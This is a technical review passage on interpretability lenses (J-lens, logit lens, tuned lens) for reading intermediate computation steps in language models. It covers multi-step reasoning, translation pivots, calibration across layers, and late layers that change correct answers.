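### "Nine" before "seven"

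In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. They took the readout at "ook", a fragment in the middle of "crookedly". The top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the last few layers, the top token switched to "edly", the fragment the model had to write next.

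Neither number appears in the output, and next-token accuracy at "ook" would not reflect the arithmetic. The logit lens also gives "nine" and then "seven" on this prompt, so the order isn't specific to the J-lens. However, only the J-lens gives "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before these numbers appear.

Over many such trials, the target almost never became the top token when the prompt didn't mention it. This is a useful control because a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. Mentioning the target had nearly the same effect as an instruction to concentrate on it, so the model doesn't need to be told to do this kind of work alongside its main task.

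A longer calculation shows the order more clearly. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through the model. In the J-lens, 21 reaches the top rank at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The analysis used only 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only two sampling steps.

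Gurnee and colleagues then checked the order of the steps without the J-lens. They took the average state over prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Adding it around layer 71 changed the model's answer to match the new value, but adding it at earlier or later layers did not. A similar edit for 42 worked around layer 79, and one for 49 worked only in the last few layers.

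Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, finds this agreement between two methods convincing. He also notes that skipping layers may make the boundaries between steps look sharper than they are. His review appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited.

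This prompt is a very clear case for the main question. A logit lens doesn't show 49 at layer 75 because the model hasn't reached it yet and is still between 21 and 42.

### Swapping one intermediate step for another

The J-lens also supplies a way to change an intermediate step. Each token has a J-lens direction at each layer, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. A swap measures how much the state contains of two such directions, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone. If "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), a swap would turn the state (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2). Real directions aren't at right angles, so the general formula is

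$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two directions, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them.

On the prompt about webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top token in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

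In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), measured as the median over successful trials. If the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "8", and the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers. The gap is hard to explain unless the model uses the intermediate step before it has the answer.

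Another experiment built a representation of each intermediate step without using the J-lens. The researchers averaged the states over prompts that imply the step in different words and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate steps. They split this representation into a part made of 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. The table shows how well each swap worked over 90 questions.

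| What the swap exchanges | New answer ranks first |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the averaged states | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6% |

So a small part of the state accounts for most of the effect, and the rest of the state acts mostly through that part at later layers. This makes the J-lens a good place to look for steps of this kind, but it isn't a complete record of them, since about 40% of the swaps failed.

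The swap often failed with numbers. In a broader test, the same swap had to change the model's answers to several questions, for example from France's capital, language and continent to China's. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words, though doubling its strength helped overall. A number can therefore be readable in the J-lens even when the model doesn't calculate with its J-lens direction.

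Swaps worked on some of the computed values in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so later layers must be calculating with it. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition relies on information the J-lens doesn't capture.

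### The tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on a two-step question whose intermediate step is Mars and whose answer is red:

| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Word fragments until about layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |

As in the earlier example of France and Paris, the tuned lens predicts the output. Once an early state indicates that a colour comes next, the lens gives the most likely colour. "Mars" appears in the tuned lens at some layers, but at lower ranks. The same pattern appears in the paper's other example prompts, where the tuned lens gives the next letter of a protein sequence and whitespace before a line break.

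This is a serious problem for claims about timing. Dating the answer by its first appearance in the tuned lens would place "red" at layer 38, before "Mars" has reached the top of the J-lens. On multi-step questions, translation likewise removes some of the lag by predicting steps that the model hasn't taken yet.

A simple check is to ask the same question about a planet of another colour. If the tuned lens also gives "red" for Neptune at layer 38, its prediction is based on the type of question, not the specific planet. If it gives "blue", one can run the original question again and replace "Mars" with "Neptune" at layers after 38. If the model's answer changes to "blue", the answer wasn't settled when the tuned lens first gave "red".

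Of the three lenses, the J-lens is the worst at predicting the model's own next token, and through most of the network its KL divergence from the final output is higher than the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want the lens to show what the state contains now. But it makes the J-lens poorly suited to drawing an accuracy curve or finding a commitment layer, since a "wrong" top token may be a correct intermediate step.

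In tests on six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the J-lens was best at finding those words in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and larger on others, such as arithmetic and rhyme. The tuned lens came last. A word counted as found if it ranked highly at any layer, so the scores measure whether a step appears, but not at which layer. Two of the sets were especially hard for the tuned lens because the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break.

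### Where the J-lens shows nothing

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38, they concentrate on a few tokens, and the top-ranked concept often stays the same across neighbouring positions. After about layer 92, they become predictions of the next token, as with "edly" in the copying example, so a word that first appears in those last layers is probably the output rather than an intermediate step.

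The early layers may look empty because they contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because their content is in a form that an averaged matrix can't translate. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so the absence of "spider" at layer 20 isn't evidence that the model hasn't identified the animal.

One of their experiments does suggest that something changes at this depth. They replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the blend's proportions. From about layer 38 onward, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't just an artifact of that method. But a model can represent two countries at once in a nameable form, so the experiment doesn't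 show that the earlier layers are empty.

The boundary also seems to differ between models. In *MicroLens*, an interactive viewer for hidden states, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used a published J-lens for Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers. On questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given city, they could read the state or country at the city's name as early as layer 7, about a fifth of the way up.

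### Average slopes and best linear fits

Both the J-lens and the tuned lens apply one matrix per layer, but only the tuned lens skips ahead to later results. Nanda's explanation is that the tuned lens uses a linear fit, which picks up whatever tends to accompany a state, including the results of later computation. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures only the effect of a tiny change to the state, and that change is too small to trigger the later computation.

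But under certain conditions the two matrices are the same. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared the averaged Jacobian with the best linear prediction of the final states. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $y = f(h)$ the average of the final states at the same and later positions. The matrix that minimises the squared error of a linear prediction, with a constant allowed, is

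$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a result known as Stein's identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = W^*$$

A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the Gaussian assumption. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best linear fit are both 3. If $h$ is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but $h^3$ equals $h$ at both points, so the best linear fit has a slope of 1.

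On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curved functions and from non-Gaussian states both shrink towards the last layer. They give this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers. This is plausible, but large errors in early layers don't show whether those layers contained anything for the lens to read.

The equality also assumes that the final state depends on a single hidden state, but attention brings in information from other positions too. Suppose the final state is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position, $h$ and $c$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The Jacobian with respect to $h$ is 1 because $c$ is held fixed, while a linear fit on $h$ alone has a slope of 1.5 because $h$ also predicts part of $c$. A fitted lens can therefore predict information that hasn't reached the position yet, even when all the states are Gaussian.

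In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, removing the constant vector from the tuned lens made its readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage at those layers therefore came from that vector, which is the same for every input and so can't be evidence that the model has begun to answer a particular question.

Gurnee and colleagues encountered the same problem with the template lens, a variant for words of several tokens. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the states just before the word would appear, and corrected for how the states vary in general. By Stein's identity, this should approximate the J-lens. The template lens found multi-token intermediate steps such as "photosynthesis" about as well as one-token ones, but it sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. So the conditions for Stein's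 identity apparently don't hold well enough to rely on the approximation when the order of steps matters.

Yan and colleagues, who describe their project as unfinished, also propose using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians, which made the lens considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. A small share of position pairs contributes most of the averaged Jacobian. In many of these pairs, the two positions are close together in the text. Others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others.

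### Replications

Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and repeated several of the experiments on new questions. The results for translation and for recognising misspelt words replicated, both in Nanda's judgement and by the review's measures. The results for rhyme and arithmetic did not. Nanda says this may be because of a mistake in the replication or because the model was weaker.

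On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate step changed the answer, but swapping the answer always worked better. The model may therefore not be working in two steps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could work out "something French" and "a capital city" separately and add them together to get "Paris". "France" would then be readable along the way without being a step that has to come first. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The timing difference in Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against the addition explanation for that model.

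Nanda regards the paper's core claims as replicated. But claims about the order of steps have less support than his verdict suggests, because arithmetic and two-step questions matter most for those claims, and the strongest evidence on them comes from Anthropic's own closed models.

An informal replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium was more negative. The J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at 33 of the 34 layers tested across the two models. This is expected, given how badly the J-lens predicts the next token in Sonnet 4.5. It also did worse on the five tokens after the next one, which is more surprising because the J-lens averages over later positions. Neither test looked for intermediate steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for the J-lens to correct.

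### Readable in two places, used in one

Gurnee and colleagues applied their swaps at every token position. This can show that the model uses an intermediate step, but not at which position. Zahedi and colleagues edited one position at a time in Gemma-3-4B-it and found that the logit lens and the J-lens are good for different edits.

The experiments used short questions and answers, such as "France" followed by "Paris". A push adds a word's direction to the state at the last token to make the model output that word. A swap replaces "France" with "Japan" at the country's token and leaves the model to compute the capital.

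| Edit | Logit lens direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards a word: first layer with at least 90% success | 6 to 8 | 22 to 30 |
| Swap of a country, layer 20 | 2% success | 73% success |
| Swap of a product whose maker is the answer, layer 21 | 16% success | 45% success |

A word's logit lens and J-lens directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 8, with an average cosine of 0.06, and become similar only near the top layers. The output head reads the logit lens direction, so a shift along it passes through the remaining layers almost unchanged. Later layers usually turn the J-lens direction into the word. A state can therefore contain "France" for use in later steps even when the logit lens doesn't show it.

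Both kinds of swap worked at most 7% of the time on antonyms and translations, while copying in the whole state from a prompt with the other word worked 80% to 88% of the time. So the states contained the words, but the J-lens ranked them poorly at their own positions until the middle layers. Words with many dictionary senses did worst, perhaps because their effects vary so much between contexts that averaging removes them. A common word like "flat" could therefore be an intermediate step without ever appearing in the J-lens.

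On two-step questions, the model didn't use the intermediate state or country at the last token, even though it was readable there. For example, on "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens at the last token shows "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin", which looks like a record of the two steps in order. But swapping "Texas" for "California" at the word "Dallas", at layer 21, changed the answer to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%. Across the questions tested, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

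On the simpler questions about countries, edits at the country's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because the information had already reached later tokens. If the same holds for Dallas, the model had finished using "Texas" before the word appeared at the last token. Someone who read only the last token would get the steps in the right order but place the first one several layers too late.

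## How to interpret what the last layers change

The last layers of a model can change the wording of its answer, its confidence in that answer, or the answer itself. An ordinary accuracy curve can't always distinguish these changes, so it helps to score each readout a second time and accept the right answer in any language or spelling. The table shows what to expect from each kind of change.

| What changes late | Accuracy, exact token | Accuracy, any wording | Agreement with the final top token | Probability of the final top token |
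|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rises late | High earlier | Rises late | Rises late |
| Confidence | Flat | Flat | Near 100% already | Rises or falls |
| Answer, from right to wrong | Falls | Falls | Rises late | Rises late |

Whether the last layers seem to correct a prediction or spoil it can depend on which answer is scored as correct. Suppose a model is translating "fleur" into Chinese, and its readout is "flower" until the last few layers, when it becomes the Chinese word. If the Chinese word is scored as correct, the readouts trail the final answer, but if "flower" is, the middle layers' readouts are correct and the final answer is wrong. Formatting can have the same effect, as with the blank line of underscores that Curth and colleagues saw in place of an answer.

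### English before Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues tested whether Llama-2 uses English as an intermediate step when neither the question nor the answer is in English. About 90% of the model's training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the logit lens gives the probability of each version directly.

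In all three sizes of Llama-2, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, the English word was more probable from about layer 41 to layer 70. The readouts in that range were confident, with an entropy of only 1 to 2 bits, compared with about 14 bits earlier. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which was Chinese here, and so would have hidden the English words.

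The model may translate the French word into English and then into Chinese. Alternatively, the middle layers may hold a concept that belongs to no language, and the output rows for English words happen to lie closest to it. A toy example shows how the second interpretation could work. The first dimension of the state represents the meaning "flower", and the second represents language, with English positive and Chinese negative. The output row is (3, 1) for the English word and (2, −2) for the Chinese one.

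| State | Contents | Logits (English, Chinese) | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | The concept only | 6, 4 | English, 88% |
| (2, 1) | The concept, marked as English | 7, 2 | English, 99% |
| (2, −2) | The concept, marked as Chinese | 4, 8 | Chinese, 98% |

The state (2, 0) has no language component, but the lens gives the English word because that word's row has the larger component along the meaning. A model trained mostly on English could plausibly have rows like these. The lens gives the same top word for (2, 1), so the top word can't show which of the two interpretations is correct.

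Wendler and colleagues favour the concept interpretation. They measured how much of each state lies in directions that the output rows use, on a scale where a typical output row scores 100%. States scored around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. So during the English phase, most of the state hardly affects the lens, and the English words describe only a small part of it. They conclude that the model's common language consists of concepts, biased towards English. They caution that their tasks were simple and that the lens can't detect anything in the state that is irrelevant to the next token. Their measurement is consistent with a language-neutral concept but doesn't show that the state contains one.

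Patching experiments provide better evidence. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which researchers could change an answer's language and concept independently, and the model determined the language at earlier layers than the concept. A state could therefore already specify Chinese output while the lens still shows an English word. Translating French words that share an English translation into Chinese would be another test. For example, "ressort" (a coil) and "printemps" (the season) are both "spring" in English. If the later layers received only the English word, they should often confuse the two Chinese translations.

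### How much of the English comes from the lens

The English phase varies with a model's training. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that the intermediate language depends on the mix of training data. In one of these studies, models adapted to a new language still formed their predictions in the original model's language until the final layers. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) cites evidence for both shared and English-biased processing. Claude 3.5 Haiku used language-neutral components together with language-specific ones, but English often dominated when languages competed.

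In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked how much the answer depends on the method. They applied three methods to the same hidden states from models reading exam questions in languages other than English. For the raw lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and used a classifier to identify their language. The third method fits a cluster to each language's hidden states at a layer and calculates which cluster a new state most likely belongs to, without using the output head.

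The raw lens gave English the most weight, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question. The clusters differed most from the raw lens between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things and that none reveals a single internal language.

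This weakens the claim that the model works in English but doesn't disprove it. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned lens may only be predicting the output language. The clusters may reflect the language of the question, which the model has to track anyway. A state could contain both a concept closest to English words and a record that the text is in Turkish, and each method would then pick up a different part.

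### Late layers that choose the script

*The Latin Substrate* found a similar pattern with scripts. Asked to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, Llama-2-13B produced the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in its middle-to-upper layers before the Devanagari characters appeared. The paper treats these readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

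Tokenisation may explain part of the pattern. The Llama-3 tokeniser splits Devanagari characters into pieces that mean little on their own, whereas many Latin fragments have their own token. A state that encodes the sound "ka" may therefore have no better match in the vocabulary than the Latin "ka". Wendler and colleagues noticed a related effect when the model only had to repeat a word. English came first in German, French and Russian, where nearly half or more of the words were split into several tokens, but Chinese rose alongside English.

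The causal evidence comes from attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads between layers 20 and 30 (of 32) strongly affected the script. Copying their outputs from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on Hindi in Latin letters made the model switch to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts when done at every generated token, and on 36% when done only at the first. Copying the outputs of five random heads had no effect. The later layers can therefore still change the script, and a readout in the wrong script may differ from the final answer only in spelling.

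The last layers may also affect which language a model uses in a longer text. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared two models tuned for Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Their readouts had a similar balance of English and non-English tokens through most layers, but in the last few, Swallow's shifted towards English and CAT-Thinking's shifted away from it. The two models may have reasoned differently even where the balance was similar, and the paper describes its lens results as suggestive.

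To measure how much of a lag comes from wording, one can add up the probabilities of all the correct translations and spellings at each layer. A longer list has more chances to match by luck, so one should score an equally long list of translations of a wrong answer the same way.

### Confidence can change while the answer stays the same

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

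$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) adapts this to readouts. It uses the probability of the model's final answer token at each earlier layer as the confidence there. Correctness depends only on the final output, so any change in ECE between layers comes from confidence alone. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its final answers all have a probability of 0.72 at layer 28 and 0.90 at the end. The ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.20 while accuracy stays at 70%. At a layer where those tokens still have probabilities near zero, the ECE would be about 0.70, but only because the answers aren't readable yet.

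The formula in *Beyond the Final Layer* also leaves out the final normalisation. If the code does the same, the early confidence scores partly reflect the magnitude of the hidden states.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, track calibration through the whole network. They note that other studies trace it to parts of the final layer, including "entropy neurons" and the null space of the unembedding matrix (the directions that the matrix ignores). Writing in an ignored direction can still affect the output, because the state is normalised before the matrix is applied. For example, if the output rows are (3, 0, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 3, 0) for "Rome", and the state is (2, 0.5, 0), "Paris" has a probability of 0.98 after the state is divided by its root mean square. If the last layer adds 4 in the third dimension, which neither row uses, the root mean square rises from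 1.19 to 2.60. All the logits shrink by the same factor, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.85, though it is still the top prediction.

In Balogh's example from GPT-2 Small, the readout after "Abraham" is "Lincoln" from the first layer on, and the perceptron in the last layer slightly lowers the probability of "Lincoln". An accuracy curve shows no change on this prompt after the first layer.

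*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of fake-news detectors in two ways and found that the choice mattered little for large effects. The first measure was the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary, and the second was the probability of the chosen answer when only the letters A and B count. The calibration errors differed by at most about 0.05 on the main results, but one small effect changed sign. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, so its probability didn't measure confidence in either answer.

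A late rise in KL divergence may also come from a change in the model's confidence. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared readouts for the same word in two contexts, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. In three models, the two predictions diverged most in the final layers, although the hidden states had become more alike again after the middle layers.

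Sharper probabilities could produce such a rise on their own. Suppose one context favours "money" over "water" by a logit difference of 1, and the other favours "water" by the same amount. The divergence between them is 0.67 bits. If the final layers multiply all the logits by four, it grows to 5.6 bits, though each context still favours the same word as before. Some predictions in the study did become nearly certain in the last layers. The example sentences are also a problem. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so the state at "bank" can't reflect it. The readouts there may differ because of the preceding words, not because the model has resolved the word's meaning.

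### False examples and the layers that follow them

The late layers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) produced this effect in *Overthinking the Truth* by giving models prompts with up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, all with wrong labels. The errors were consistent within each prompt, so if one positive film review was labelled "negative", they all were. Their tests covered 11 models and 14 datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics.

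The scoring rule removes one common source of misleading results. With two possible labels, a readout counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median probability across the dataset. A layer that always favours "positive" to the same degree therefore gains nothing from that bias.

In the early layers, accuracy was much the same whether the examples were true or false. In later layers, it rose with true examples and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues place the split at the layer where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. For GPT-J, a 28-layer model, this was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The readout at layer 16 was more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset.

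They suspected late attention heads, which could copy labels from the false examples. To test this, they removed either the attention heads or the perceptrons from the later layers, or removed those layers entirely, which is the same as a logit-lens readout. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5.

| Model | False examples, full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late perceptrons | True examples, full model | No late attention |
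|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, removing only the attention in the late layers recovers almost as much accuracy as removing those layers entirely, and it reduces accuracy only slightly when the examples are true. The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX-20B.

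To find the individual heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues then used a toy dataset to pick the five heads in GPT-J that attended most to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing these five, about 1% of the model's heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy dataset, the chosen heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's.

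Whether the final answer is a mistake depends on the task. A language model learns to predict what comes next, and after 40 consistently wrong labels, the next label is probably wrong too. The late layers may therefore be predicting the text better while classifying less accurately. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell in late layers when the labels were random and there was no consistent rule to follow. But with 40 examples, random labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by only 15 points relative to true labels, while consistently false labels lowered it by 28.

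### A letter count that loses out at the end

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studied a mistake that models make even without a misleading prompt. It asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter appears in a word, using 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

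Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they found the right count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including on prompts that the model got wrong. The probes were not trained on the test words, so they can't have memorised them. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the probes' accuracy stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B, the only model with results for that position. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the two positions.

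The researchers then used the lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened most in the last two layers. On average, the perceptron in the second-to-last layer added 4 points, the attention heads in the last layer added 9, and the perceptron in the last layer added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last perceptron accounted for nearly all the late widening, adding 7.5 points. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* calls these components "negative circuits" that suppress the right answer.

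The gap can also widen without suppression if the last layer scales up all the logits. Suppose the right count is 2, and the logits for 1, 2 and 3 are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The probability of 1 is then 7 percentage points higher than that of 2. If the last layer multiplies all three logits by four, this gap grows to 33 points and the probability of 2 falls from 33% to 27%, although 2 was never in the lead. The lens results include only prompts that the model answered wrongly, so sharper probabilities will usually favour the wrong answer in this sample.

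A last layer that promotes the answer 1 on every prompt would also look like suppression here. The right count is 2 or 3 in most of the cases Qwen gets wrong, so such a layer would widen the gap in these cases, but it would help whenever the right count is 1. Comparing the same component's effect on prompts with each of the three answers would show whether it suppresses the right answer or just promotes 1.

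Some causal evidence suggests that late components can be harmful. When the researchers copied the output of one last-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt where the model favoured the correct answer into an altered prompt, the preference for the correct answer fell by a small amount, 10% to 15% of the difference between the prompts. Unlike the failure in the animal-counting study, which was attributed to the output rows, this one seems to come partly from the late layers themselves. However, the results don't establish that the correct count ever ranked first.

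### A middle layer that predicts better than the output

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tuned-lens readouts predicted letters generated by random processes better than the model's own output did. The paper suggests that later layers shift the predictions towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

The model's hidden states contain the information for a better prediction. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the process's hidden states, which are all an ideal predictor needs, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Yet in the four main examples, the output of Qwen3.5-9B was only about as accurate as a predictor that uses the true process but sees only the last 4 to 11 letters.

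The lens may still have produced the better prediction itself, through the averaging described earlier. Suppose the true probability of the next letter is 0.7, but an irrelevant feature of the context makes the model predict 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. A lens that can't detect that feature will learn to output 0.7. The model's predictions are then off by 0.036 bits on average and the lens's are exact, even though no part of the model predicts 0.7.

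This is more likely because the lenses were fitted to states from the same sequences they were tested on, with about 10,000 training positions per process and roughly 17 million weights per layer in Qwen3.5-9B. Each lens could therefore learn what the model tends to predict for that process. Lenses fitted on ordinary text would be a fairer test, and a raw lens would be fairer still because it isn't trained and so can't learn an average.

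### Did the model know the right answer?

When an early readout beats the final output, this is often taken as a sign that the model knew the answer and then failed to give it. The strongest evidence for this comes from the tests with false examples. The scoring there gives no credit for always preferring one label, and removing a few late attention heads restored some of the correct answers in the final output. In those cases, the rest of the network must have had access to the right classification. Halawi and colleagues add that a correct logit-lens readout is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it uses a direction that the model itself uses to produce its output.

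They also tested whether the labels' meaning mattered by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the early readouts no longer beat chance. Their success with the original labels therefore depended on a link the model had learned before it saw the prompt, between a review's content and the word "positive". That counts as knowing the sentiment in a modest sense, but it doesn't mean that the model had worked out which answer was true and decided to give another.

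With false examples, GPT-J's readout at layer 16 scored 47.7%. This is better than guessing, which would score about 40% at most on average because more than half of the datasets have three or more labels. But it is far too low to show that the model generally has the right answer and then discards it.

The rival explanation is that the early readout is a default guess that happens to be right. Suppose the correct count is 1 on 70 of 100 questions, and the middle layers always favour 1. Their accuracy is 70%. If the later layers compute a count but get it right only half the time, accuracy falls to 50%, and the model appears to lose an answer it had. If the questions were split equally among the three possible counts, the default would score only 33%. Early readouts also favour common tokens, which makes chance matches more likely in ordinary text.

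Looking at many layers and picking the best one afterwards makes the problem worse. Balogh recorded when each correct next token in Wikipedia text first became the tuned lens's top prediction in GPT-2 Small. About 47% of the tokens were the top prediction at the starting vector or after at least one of the 12 layers, but only 39% were at the end. The 8% difference consists of tokens that ranked first earlier but not at the end. Later layers may have wrongly overruled some of these correct answers, but with 13 readouts per token, some must also have matched by chance.

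As with probes, changing a fact in the prompt helps to distinguish an early answer based on the prompt from a default guess that happens to be right, since a default guess will stay the same. Researchers can then choose the layer on one set of questions, test it on another, and remove the late components suspected of changing the early answer. If this restores the right answer in the final output for each version of the question, a default guess is no longer a good explanation.

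## What stopping early shows about the lag

Ordinary training scores only a model's last readout, so it doesn't directly train the earlier hidden states to suit the output head. To test how much of the lag this explains, one can score the early readouts during training too. This should remove most of the lag if the early layers already hold the answer in a form the head can't read, but leave much of it if they haven't yet computed the answer. Engineers have run this experiment many times because a model with good early readouts can stop at a middle layer and skip the remaining computation, a technique called early exit.

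### Adding a loss at earlier layers

The usual method scores the readout at every layer and takes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\mathcal{L}_\ell, \qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the loss at layer $\ell$, which is low when the readout gives the correct next token a high probability. Ordinary training puts all the weight on the last layer.

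The weights on each layer's loss set the tradeoff between early predictions and the final one. Suppose training could produce either of two versions of a model. Version A has a loss of 4.0 at the middle layer and 2.0 at the end, and version B has 2.5 and 2.1. If the middle layer has weight $w$ and the last layer has the rest, B has the lower weighted loss when $1.5w > 0.1(1-w)$, or when $w$ is above about 0.06. Even a small weight on the middle layer can therefore lead to a slightly worse final output. Early and final predictions conflict because a hidden state has limited room, and the part that encodes the next token can't also carry information for later layers.

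It also matters when the early losses are added. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) tested this on versions of Google's Gemma that reuse their layers. Adding the losses during the main training made the final output significantly worse, even when they were given small weights. Adding them in a separate stage afterwards preserved the final output's quality.

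Two further choices affect what the experiment can show. The first is whether all layers share one output head. If they do, the states have to adapt to that head and the early readout is exactly the logit lens, whereas separate heads can adapt to each layer's states. The second is whether to skip late layers at random during training, which some recipes do so that the model relies on them less.

### CALM

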